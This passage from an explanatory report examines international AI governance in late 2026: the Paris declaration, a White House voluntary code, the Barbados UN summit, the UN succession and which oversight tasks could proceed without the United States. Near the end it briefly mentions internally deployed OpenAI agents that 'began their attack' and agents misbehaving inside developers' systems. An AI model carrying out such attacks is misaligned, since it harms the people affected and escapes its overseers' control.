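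This is the clearest request by a group of governments for the kind of body that Guterres called for in 2023. Its supporters span several regions and include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported a 21st country the next day. Kazakhstan also signed the treaty for China's organisation, so a government can evidently support both. But neither the United States nor China was on the first list, and the word "explore" does not commit the supporters to creating anything.

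The second declaration came out of a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and Britain, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of tests and results, and better sharing of information on serious incidents. Governments also promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training.

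The French safety group CeSIA complains that the declaration is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The wording supports this criticism, since developers agreed to help independent evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company could claim to comply by doing what it already does. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint mechanism for incidents "would help".

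The Paris declaration could be useful to a UN body. American companies signed it although their government was not among the original signatories, so some cooperation is possible even if Washington refuses to take part. If the signatories publish results in a common format, as they promise, the Scientific Panel could use them without new power to demand them. The risk is that the coalition becomes permanent and tests models mainly for its own members' languages and needs.

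#### The White House code

In September 2026 Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The code covers companies that no other government can easily regulate, and it could start without a law or a treaty. But the companies made their promise to the US president, so other governments have no obvious way to enforce it.

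The executives also disagree about how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development that month, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to press ahead. A voluntary code is weakest in this situation because a company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not.

The code could help a UN body if companies published the safety reports they wrote under it. The US government could also use the code to argue against such a body, by telling other governments that the industry was already regulating itself.

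### The Barbados summit

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society groups attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

The summit issued nothing binding. Its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland's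 minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had taken up the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Guterres used the occasion to ask governments to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. It would include:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
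- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply all this.

He described the joint call from Bridgetown more cautiously, as a request to "begin discussions". A government could therefore support the call without accepting his deadline.

A year is enough for the less demanding parts. Governments committed to the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024 and agreed on how both would work 11 months later. Governments could use the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 to settle common terms and a form for reporting incidents, and the Assembly could take up the result when its next session opens that September.

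Independent oversight is much harder. Guterres did not specify who would carry it out or whether governments would have to admit the overseers. If overseers could only read what companies publish, they would mostly repeat the Panel's work. Giving them the power to demand access would require a treaty. Guterres also told the summit that countries need not all manage AI risks in the same way. That flexibility makes the framework easier to accept, but a government could cite it to keep the overseers out.

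### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which needs nine votes and no veto. In practice, the Council narrows the field with secret straw polls. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) describes the latest, held on 30 November. The table shows the results for four of the eight candidates, from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

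| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, head of UNCTAD | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, diplomat from the United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but would fail if either of two permanent members vetoed her. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto, whereas three permanent members had opposed her ten days earlier.

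The Council has not chosen a successor, so there is no successor's view on AI to report. The candidates' current jobs are only weak clues to their views. Grynspan's agency works on technology and development, so she might prioritize the fund and the training network. Grossi runs the agency that researchers most often suggest copying for AI. Nusseibeh's government signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, but her own opinion may differ.

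The choice of Guterres's successor matters because the Secretary-General directs ODET, can bring a matter to the Council, and recommends the members of the Scientific Panel. Hickok and colleagues note that the successor will also inherit several unfinished projects, including a pledge on child safety and an initiative to make AI's environmental effects more transparent. Guterres said he would advise his successor that proper controls on AI are necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

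If the Council does not agree on a successor to Guterres in time, some diplomats expect a UN under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. That person could keep the Panel's secretariat running but would probably hesitate to press governments on a new framework. Several weeks under a caretaker would use up part of the year Guterres asked for. Even a successor chosen in December would have little time to prepare, and would need US support on many other issues, including the UN's unpaid bills.

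### What could work without the United States

Whether a body needs the United States depends on the task.

| Task | Possible without the United States? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs maps | Yes | Each government can supply its own information |
| Capability maps from published research | Yes | The experts serve in a personal capacity |
| Training and local test data | Yes, with less money | Other donors and training centres can provide them |
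| Shared computing power | Partly | American companies design most advanced AI chips |
| Incident reports | Partly | Victims can report, but only what they notice |
| Safety standards | Partly | Other large markets can require them |
| Access to unreleased models | Only if companies agree | US law could forbid it |
| Verification | No | Inspectors need to enter American sites |
| Binding Council decisions | Only if it abstains | It has a veto |

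The Scientific Panel has published a report and two briefs despite American opposition, which shows that the first two tasks are possible. UNESCO can still assess Kenya's or Chile's needs after the United States leaves the agency at the end of December. But it would lose American money, so governments that want this work would have to pay more themselves.

The regional computing pools proposed in Barbados would need thousands of advanced chips, and the United States restricts exports of some of them. A US government that opposed the pools could use these restrictions to delay them without casting a vote at the UN. Poorer countries could reduce this risk by starting with training and test data, which need far fewer chips.

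Incident reporting may be the best task for testing cooperation. Stokel-Walker reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders and gives incident monitoring as an example. Australia could have reported the break-in without American permission once it knew about it. But if an agent misbehaved only inside its developer's systems, a foreign government would not learn about it unless the company chose to disclose it or American law required disclosure.

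Macron's idea of tying market access to safety principles would give standards the most force. If the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada all required an independent test before a company could sell a frontier model there, an American company would have to submit its model for testing or give up those customers, whatever the US government thought of the UN. Poorer countries could then rely on the results. But the United States might respond with tariffs, and a company could still use an untested model internally, which is where the OpenAI agents were running when they began their attack.

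Verification cannot get around a refusal in this way. Inspectors would need to enter data centres, read training records and examine models that nobody outside the company can use, and much of this is on American territory. An agreement without the United States could cover China's laboratories at most. China is unlikely to open them while American ones stay closed, and Washington has little reason to accept inspectors if China does not. Both would have to join, so their bilateral talks matter more for verification than anything the Assembly is likely to adopt.

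Oweke expects that any role for the UN beyond hosting frank discussions will depend on persuading the US government and its allies to invest in it, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". The digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad argues that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the power to slow or stop AI, but that the UN can still protect everyone else's interests.

Going ahead with a body that China joined and the United States boycotted might confirm the American suspicion that authoritarian governments would shape the rules, and make it harder for a later American president to join. The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration could reduce that risk, since many of them are American allies. They could start with incident reports and shared tests, keep these open to American experts and companies, and leave inspections for a separate treaty.
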